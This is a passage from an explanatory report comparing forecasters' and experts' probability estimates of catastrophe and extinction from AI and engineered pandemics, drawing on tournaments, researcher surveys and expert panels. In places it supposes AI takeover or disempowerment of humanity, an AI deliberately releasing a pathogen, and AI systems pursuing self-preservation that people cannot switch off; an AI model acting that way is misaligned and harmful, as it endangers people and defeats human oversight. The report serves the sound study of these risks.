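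Paying people for accuracy is difficult on long-run questions that won't be settled until 2100. For these, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other forecasters' answers and earn more the closer they come. This encourages them to think carefully about what well-informed people would conclude, but it can reward accuracy only to the extent that the other forecasters are accurate. People who score well on it also tend to forecast short-run events accurately, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

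The debate changed few minds, and the two groups did not converge even after participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, so the results so far give planners no simple reason to discard either group's estimates.

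### What the tournament's participants expected

The superforecasters thought most of the danger from AI would come after 2050. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.01% and of extinction at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Their estimates for 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction.

The forecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI. But they put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, a fifth of their estimate for AI. Of these two risks, a planner using their estimates would therefore prioritize nuclear weapons to avoid mass death and AI to avoid extinction.

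The tournament's specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons as well as AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the ratio was about eight. The similar ratios suggest that at least some of the AI gap comes from a general difference between people who specialize in a danger and people who don't, rather than from something specific to machine learning.

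The institute also separated the answers of specialists on a question's subject, experts from other fields, and the 15 generalist risk scholars. Medians from such small groups are imprecise. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the median's 95% confidence interval was twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for specialists and for experts from other fields, and five times for the generalists. These intervals measure uncertainty about the median, not how uncertain each forecaster felt, and they don't correct for who chose to take part.

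Participants who were best at predicting others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best-scoring specialists also gave lower extinction estimates than their colleagues, often by a factor of ten. A planner who trusted reciprocal scoring as a mark of skill and narrowed the panel accordingly would therefore get lower estimates.

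Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Across superforecasters and specialists together, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Those figures leave out seven people who answered exactly zero. A planner who included every answer in the set of priors would have a range that starts at zero.

Many superforecasters also seem to have doubted that AI would become very powerful. In a separate survey, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.225% overall, and 1% if AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. A person who held both views would have to put the chance of such AI arriving by then at 22.5% or less, because a higher chance would by itself imply an overall risk above 0.225%. This is only a rough indication, since a group's medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs should be.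 The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises in 2023 put the chance of AGI alone by 2070 at 40%.

The groups disagreed much less about how to divide resources than about the probabilities, which differed by a factor of eight. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that in the closing survey superforecasters gave slightly more of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons. A grantmaker would get similar advice from both groups on where to send the next grant, but the total amount worth spending would still depend on the probability.

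### Machine learning researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* about its methods. The questions have stayed nearly identical, which makes the series unusually useful for tracking change. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey from about 700 participants and two publication venues to 2,778 participants and six venues.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that round. The general question was how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers.

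Researchers could type any number, and they did not all see the same version of the question. One version covered only disasters that result from people failing to control advanced AI systems. Its median answer was 10%, twice the median for disaster from AI advances in general, even though the narrower event should be less likely. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much mentioning loss of control can alter an estimate.

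News coverage made it even less clear which outcome the estimates described. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the January 2024 headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a researcher who answered 5% might have assigned almost all of that probability to disempowerment, with everyone still alive.

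AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, describes the method. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR, the main machine learning and AI venues. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers.

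The median estimate doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. The median probably exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the pooled 2024 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few percentage points fewer had done so, the median would have dropped below 10%, perhaps to the next popular answer. A small shift in opinion can therefore double the median.

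In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey of researchers that had the same median. A quarter answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%. About three-quarters of these researchers put the risk at 1% or higher, so Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is too strong. A planner might consider a 1% risk of a danger this large enough to justify substantial spending on prevention, in which case the disagreement would matter mainly for more costly measures.

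With a response rate of 10%, the survey's results could be biased in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, while busy researchers who consider the subject settled may ignore the survey. AI Impacts thinks the sample also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have published less at these venues in recent years. These researchers work with the most capable systems, so any panel that relies on the survey has a serious gap.

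*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a 2026 video series by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose earlier answers to Carlsmith's premises came to 9%, now said at least 10%. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show what the typical employee thinks.

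In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These findings are compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since someone can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about nearer problems. But they suggest that many of the researchers came up with an estimate because they were asked for one.

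### How much the wording can move an estimate

Estimates in the AI Impacts survey also varied widely between similar questions. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. If the same people's answers can differ this much between two descriptions of similar events, a twofold or threefold difference between separate groups answering separate questions is weak evidence that the groups really disagree.

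The scale on the answer form also affects estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on another, which used odds and gave different examples of unlikely events. The form would probably have less influence on experts who had already thought about the subject, and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. But the gap between those two groups is less than a factor of ten, so even a much smaller effect could rival it.

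Who happens to be surveyed can matter more than either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median respondent chose the band from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. The adapted question also included the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development with no restraints.

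In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He argues that their answers are not independent judgments and probably echo their training data, including the published surveys of experts. Averaging them with those surveys would count some of the same researchers twice.

### Safety leaders

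Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security included leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The organizers asked them, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine respondents let the organizers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

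This group is larger than the group of alignment researchers among Carlsmith's reviewers, but it is not a sample of a discipline. The attendees share a concern and professional contacts, and they work on policy and advocacy as well as technical research. Some readers objected that the invitations favored one cluster within AI safety, and that researchers from competing clusters would have answered differently. The organizers accept that the sample probably leans towards people who already believe the risks deserve special attention.

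Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One wrote that it wouldn't count as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. A third thought full extinction would be fairly hard to achieve and expected most of the risk to come from events such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some may have counted a permanent dictatorship established this way as disempowerment, although it isn't an AI takeover.

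A rough conversion shows how the gap between the groups depends on the outcome being estimated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time over the following three centuries. If the safety leaders' 25% came entirely from AI takeover, his guess would imply a 6% chance of extinction from AI, compared with the 3% given by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The groups would then differ by a factor of two, whereas their published medians differ by a factor of eight. The true factor might be smaller, because some of the safety leaders' risk comes from other causes and some of the extinctions would happen after 2100. But this is one person's guess, and people who expect AI to seek the planet's resources might put the chance of extinction after a takeover much higher.

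This community has given high estimates before. A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, compared its figures with a database of published estimates. The reader found the survey's figures notably higher than Ord's or Carlsmith's, but warned that the definitions differed.

The median summit respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it earlier tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (−0.25 squared), so leaders who agreed on the date could still give very different estimates of the risk.

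### A panel that includes economists

LEAP is the only one of the four projects that deliberately recruits economists alongside AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys tracking what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. The institute surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public at the same time.

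In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities that AI will directly cause a catastrophe were:

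| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median estimate of risk is about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. A planner who wants a single figure needs a probability for each scenario. If slow progress has a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, the risk by 2100 would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. This is a rough figure because actual progress could fall between the two scenarios, and combining medians is not the same as combining each person's own estimates.

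The panel's 2% estimate for slow progress is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, and its 10% estimate for rapid progress is close to the AI experts' 12%. The match may be a coincidence, as the people and dates differ. Still, the panel's estimates under different assumptions about the next few years were about as far apart as those of the superforecasters and AI experts.

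The experts also estimated the total risk of catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, their median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed 67% of their own total to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other danger, so it is hard to imagine a war or pandemic without it. A planner with separate budgets for AI and pandemics would have to decide which one covers a pandemic that AI helped someone cause.

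Superforecasters sometimes give higher risk estimates than experts do. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

Surveys can use the same word for very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 international experts through a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers over several rounds. It defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, so the two surveys' probabilities for "catastrophic" harm don't belong in the same set of priors.

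### Do economists and computer scientists disagree?

LEAP should be the best source on whether academic discipline affects estimates, because its economists, computer scientists, industry professionals and policy staff all answer the same questions at the same time. According to an early summary of the panel's forecasts, the differences between these four groups are small. If that also holds for forecasts of catastrophe, replacing the panel's economists with its computer scientists would not change the median much.

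The evidence is incomplete. The early waves mostly concerned how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it, and experts who agree on those subjects may still disagree about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The institute reports a single median for all experts in its highlights from the ninth wave. The panel's economists may also be unusual, since an economist who joins a long-running survey about AI has probably studied it already. Economists who work on trade or pensions might give quite different answers.

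Even the early results need careful reading. One LEAP question about scenarios for AI progress used intersubjective resolution, which means that participants predicted how a group of people would later judge what happened. That is not quite the same as predicting the event itself. After the blogger titotal criticized how the institute had described the answers, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project.

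The other surveys indirectly support the early summary, because estimates vary more within a group than between groups. Among machine learning researchers in December 2024, the 75th-percentile estimate was 25 times the 25th-percentile estimate. The safety leaders' median was two and a half times the machine learning researchers' median, and part of that gap comes from how the questions were worded. About one in four machine learning researchers gave an estimate at least as high as the safety leaders' median.

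## How far apart are the groups' estimates of pandemic risk?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (XPT), AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. For engineered pathogens, the biorisk experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post Williams wrote with the institute, describes these answers in detail.

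### What the tournament's participants estimated

The institute worried that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill everyone might help an attacker, so it kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. Participants estimated those risks in separate surveys at the beginning and end, without giving reasons. In the main tournament, forecasters worked in teams to debate a milder question, the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

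| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
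| Non-engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The groups' estimates are very far apart only for extinction from engineered pathogens. Dividing each median by the median for the next less severe outcome gives a rough idea of how likely each group thinks a pandemic is to get worse. Once an engineered pathogen has killed 1% of humanity, the implied chance that it will kill 10% is 20% for the superforecasters and 29% for the experts. Once it has killed 10%, the implied chance of extinction is about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts. The hundredfold gap on extinction therefore combines a less than fourfold gap on the chance that a pathogen kills 10% of humanity with a roughly 27-fold gap on the chance of extinction after that. These ratios are approximate, partly because the 1% question came from a different part of the tournament.

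The experts' and superforecasters' median estimates span 0.8% to 3% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and 0.01% to 1% for extinction. The two groups differ most on extinction, where the experts' training helps them least because no discipline studies the step from catastrophe to extinction.

The gap grew during the tournament. Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters lowered their median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. The medians moved the same way among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts don't explain the change. The surveys didn't collect reasons, so it is hard to tell why the superforecasters changed their estimates.

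The groups also differ over when the danger will come. The superforecasters' median for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The experts' medians were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, converts these figures into annual risks. If the risk r is constant over n years, and the probability of the event rises from P₁ to P₂ in that time, then

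(1 − r)ⁿ = (1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)

Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.35% (1 − (0.92 / 0.9878)^(1/20)), compared with 0.06% for the superforecasters. After 2050, both groups' forecasts imply about 0.05% a year, so nearly all of their disagreement on this question concerns the years before then. The experts' annual risk may fall because they expect vaccines and disease surveillance to catch up with the threat, or because they chose three plausible-looking numbers without working out the annual risks. According to the study, the forecasts are too noisy to rely on heavily.

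For non-engineered pathogens, forecasters could start from history. Most teams put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which several teams extrapolated to a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups' final estimates were far lower. The superforecasters' 3.63% implies an annual rate about a seventh of the historical one, and the experts' 8.14% implies about a third. Forecasters most often justified the reduction by citing modern medicine. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure to a disease, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in today's connected world only a pathogen new to everyone could do the same.

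*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the tournament's peer-reviewed results, describes the specialists as more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. That is consistent with the hundredfold gap on pathogens if the comparison is in percentage points, because the specialists' median for extinction exceeds the superforecasters' by 2.62 points for AI and by 0.99 points for engineered pathogens. If a planner uses the specialists' medians instead of the superforecasters', the amount worth paying to remove the whole risk rises more for AI in absolute terms, but by a far larger multiple for pathogens.

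Some decisions come out the same whichever group the planner trusts. *The Returns to Science* considers whether the world would gain from pausing science for a year, since new knowledge may make engineered pandemics easier to cause. In its simplest version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.39%, mostly through longer life, but exposes both of them to one more year of danger. The benefit and harm are equal when the added risk of death is half of 0.39%, or about 0.2% a year. A fuller model puts the break-even point at 0.12%. The study estimates from the tournament forecasts that the added risk is 0.002% to 0.04% a year, so science comes out ahead on either group's figures. But the calculation assumes that a pandemic would leave civilization intact. If a pause could change the chance of extinction, a different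 model is needed, according to the study, and the gap between 0.01% and 1% could then matter a great deal.

### Who the biorisk experts were

Williams counts fourteen biorisk experts. Eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors, one was a professor and two held other advisory or strategic posts, with some people having more than one role. Six specialized in health security, two in technology policy, two in forecasting infectious disease, two in computational biology, one in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. Virology is not listed, and the two disease forecasters were the closest to epidemiology.

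The institute's general description of the tournament lists twelve biorisk experts among its 80 experts, two fewer than the other account, and neither explains the difference. The twelve come from a list that puts each expert in a single category. The other two may have had relevant expertise but been put by the analysts in another category, such as the generalists who study long-run risks, though this is a guess. A difference of two people matters in a group this small.

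Only seven of the fourteen answered the final survey, and the 1% figure is the median of their answers. It could have changed a lot if one or two people near the middle had dropped out or changed their minds. By contrast, 73 superforecasters answered.

The institute found some of these experts through a post on a forum for effective altruists. Its researchers said they would expect the group to worry more about catastrophe than attendees of a large conference on global health security. They also said it was unclear what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like, since no list of them exists. The 1% is best read as the view of a few people who were already interested in extinction risk, several of them early in their careers.

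Other published estimates don't settle which group is closer to the truth, because they use different definitions and span the whole range between the two groups' figures. The seven experts' estimates of extinction risk from engineered and non-engineered pathogens add up to 1.01%, and the superforecasters' add up to 0.012%. Williams compares these totals with Toby Ord's 3.3% for an existential catastrophe by 2120, a 2021 Metaculus forecast of 0.17% for the loss of more than 95% of humanity by 2100, and a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong of 0.01% for an "infinite impact" by 2115.

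### Similar forecasts of leaks and attacks

Participants also forecast the events that might start a pandemic. When it was unclear whether an outbreak began with a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, the institute planned to count it as a fraction of an event. For example, if a panel of experts put the chance of an escape at 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

| Median forecast for the period to 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
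|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill more than 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states that kill more than 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill more than 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attacks by states that kill more than 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Countries that people will think have a bioweapons program | 7 | 10.5 |

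None of these answers suggests a hundredfold disagreement between the two groups. The superforecasters expected slightly more laboratory escapes than the experts, and more of the largest attacks. The experts expected more small attacks and more countries with weapons programs, though the superforecasters gave a higher probability that a panel of experts would believe the United States had one.

Williams offers two possible explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their estimates of the overall risk with their estimates of particular routes to it. Or the experts may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose.

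The experts' zeros support the idea that some people didn't connect their answers. The same group gave a median 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050. If attackers caused even a small part of that risk, the average number of attacks killing over 100,000 people should be above zero. Both medians could be right if almost all the danger came from accidents or from AI. But some experts may have entered the most likely number of attacks when the question called for the average. Someone who sees an 8% chance of one attack and no chance of more should answer 0.08, although the most likely number is zero.

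The size of the events explains much of the puzzle. The question on laboratory escapes set a threshold of 1,000 deaths, while extinction would mean about 8 billion. Two groups can agree on how often pathogens escape and still disagree about whether the worst escape could kill everyone. Most of the hundredfold gap comes from estimates of what happens after a pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity, so no forecast about leaks or attacks on the scale of 1,000 deaths could have revealed it.

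In the teams' written arguments, forecasters disagreed about the earlier steps. Many doubted that states would want biological weapons, because they are hard to aim and other weapons are easier to use. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, and that a few people might want to kill indiscriminately. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether an attacker would succeed in using it. Williams did not say which arguments came from experts.

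### Biologists, biosecurity experts and AI

A later Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed more people who work with pathogens or on defenses against them. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates.

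The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. Participants then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models could do. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a model matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% when they assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This order is strange, since non-experts making live virus seems more alarming than a model scoring well on a test. The experts may have thought that a model as good as top virologists would help with many pathogens besides influenza, but the difference between the medians is small and could also be noise.

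If half of non-experts could make influenza, safeguards would bring the median estimate most of the way back down, from 1.25% to 0.4%, provided that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

The institute described the superforecasters' results as "similar", though its summary gives separate figures only for the experts. The gap between the two groups was therefore far less than a hundredfold. But these estimates were for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is a far smaller event than extinction.

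The experts can be divided only roughly by field, because 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Another 11 reported expertise in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. The summary reports one median for all 46, so it doesn't show whether biologists gave lower risk estimates than biosecurity experts. Even with separate medians, comparing 8 people with 11 would be weak evidence.

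The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, later found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate should then be 1.5%, five times the 0.3% baseline. The two figures are consistent only if the experts thought a model had at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because a higher chance would put the overall risk above 0.3% even if there were no risk without a pass. But an expert who learns that a model has passed doesn't have to adopt the 1.5%. They might conclude that the test was easier than they had thought, or that a good score is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do in a laboratory.

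### What virologists and epidemiologists have estimated

Few surveys report respondents' disciplines. The largest that does, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, concerns a past pandemic. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on whether the virus had passed to people from an animal or escaped during research. According to Medical Brief, John Halstead, a political philosopher making a documentary on the subject, proposed the survey after finding many claims about what most experts believed but no data.

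A survey on the origin of COVID-19 drew responses from 168 scientists from 47 countries, according to a digest of *Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (Enserink 2024), a news story in *Science*. About 46% were virologists and 44% epidemiologists, or more than 70 of each. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. Most gave an accident at least some chance, and about a fifth thought it the more likely explanation. Ackerman and colleagues report that experts from different backgrounds held similar views.

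The fields differed more about the future. Virologists put the chance that a future pandemic would stem from a laboratory accident at 8%, compared with 21%, presumably among the other respondents. These are probabilities that an accident would cause a given pandemic, not that a pandemic will occur. If pandemics of any origin began on average once in 40 years, 8% would mean a pandemic caused by an accident about once in 500 years, and 21% about once in 190 years. The figures also cover accidents with unaltered viruses, so they cannot be used as estimates of the risk of engineered pandemics. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.6, which is modest compared with the spread of answers in the AI surveys. The disagreement concerns laboratory accidents, a subject on which virologists have both the most experience and the most to lose from stricter rules.

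About 78% of respondents were not familiar with DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal to alter bat coronaviruses, which people who suspect a laboratory accident often cite. A third claimed to know a paper that the researchers had made up, so some of the 22% who said they knew DEFUSE may also have been mistaken or bluffing. A virologist who hasn't followed the argument over the origin of COVID-19 can still judge how a virus evolves. But Ballantyne's definition of an expert requires having the relevant evidence as well as skill, and many respondents did not meet it on the question of COVID-19's origin.

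Superforecasters worked on the same question between December 2023 and February 2024. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), which Halstead commissioned, reports that they exchanged more than 750 comments. Like the specialists, these generalists considered a natural origin more likely than an accident, and they gave other causes, including deliberate release, a probability of only 1%.

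Gary Ackerman had also worked on an earlier Delphi study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), which examined how far experts agree about biological weapons. It appeared in *Science* while the US government was reviewing the kind of research that had produced the altered bird flu viruses. Boddie and colleagues argued that the security risks of such research cannot be assessed without first establishing how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse. They described this kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty". Their study was about the threat of attack and the misuse of research, and several more things would have to happen before either killed hundreds of millions of people.

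No known survey has asked virologists or epidemiologists, as groups, for the probability that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction. The closest evidence for each field is about less severe outcomes or other questions.

| Group | Most severe outcome it has estimated |
|---|---|
| Virologists | Whether a future pandemic would begin with a laboratory accident |
| Epidemiologists | The same |
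| Laboratory biologists and biosecurity experts | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 |
| The tournament's biorisk experts | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 |

Individual virologists and epidemiologists may have estimated the risk of extinction from a pandemic in private, or in surveys that didn't record their field. A planner who wants to include their disciplines' views on extinction among the priors would have to collect them. For now, in a range of 0.01% to 1%, the lower end comes from 73 superforecasters and the upper end from seven people.

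## Why do the groups disagree?

Specialists in a danger may give higher estimates because they know more about it, which would give a planner reason to lean towards their estimates. They may also have been afraid before they chose the work, in which case their estimates would be weaker evidence of what people learn by studying the subject. The disagreement could also come from a more general difference in outlook, such as how fast people think the world usually changes. Most of the evidence on these explanations concerns AI, and most of the studies are small.

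### Do the less worried know less?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field had emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom had done the same fellowship in Cambridge.

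Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One safety term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue certain common sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other respondents.

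Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
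| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers' averages are also all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

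The correlation could also arise because people who fear AI are more likely to read about concepts such as instrumental convergence than people who find the fear silly. The more concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so if gaps in knowledge discredit an opinion, they discredit opinions on both sides.

An experiment within the survey could help separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If knowledge causes concern, people who read a warning should have become more worried than people who read the article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to distinguish the effect from chance. Only 87 people reached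 this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the research.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven participants who were concerned about AI and eleven who were skeptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

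The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain the remaining gap of more than 160-fold. The skeptics may still have lacked the technical background to judge some of those arguments, since nine were superforecasters and only two were specialists.

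### Who enters a field, and who profits from it

People often take up alignment research because they already worry about AI. Consistent with this, the tournament's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a top priority.

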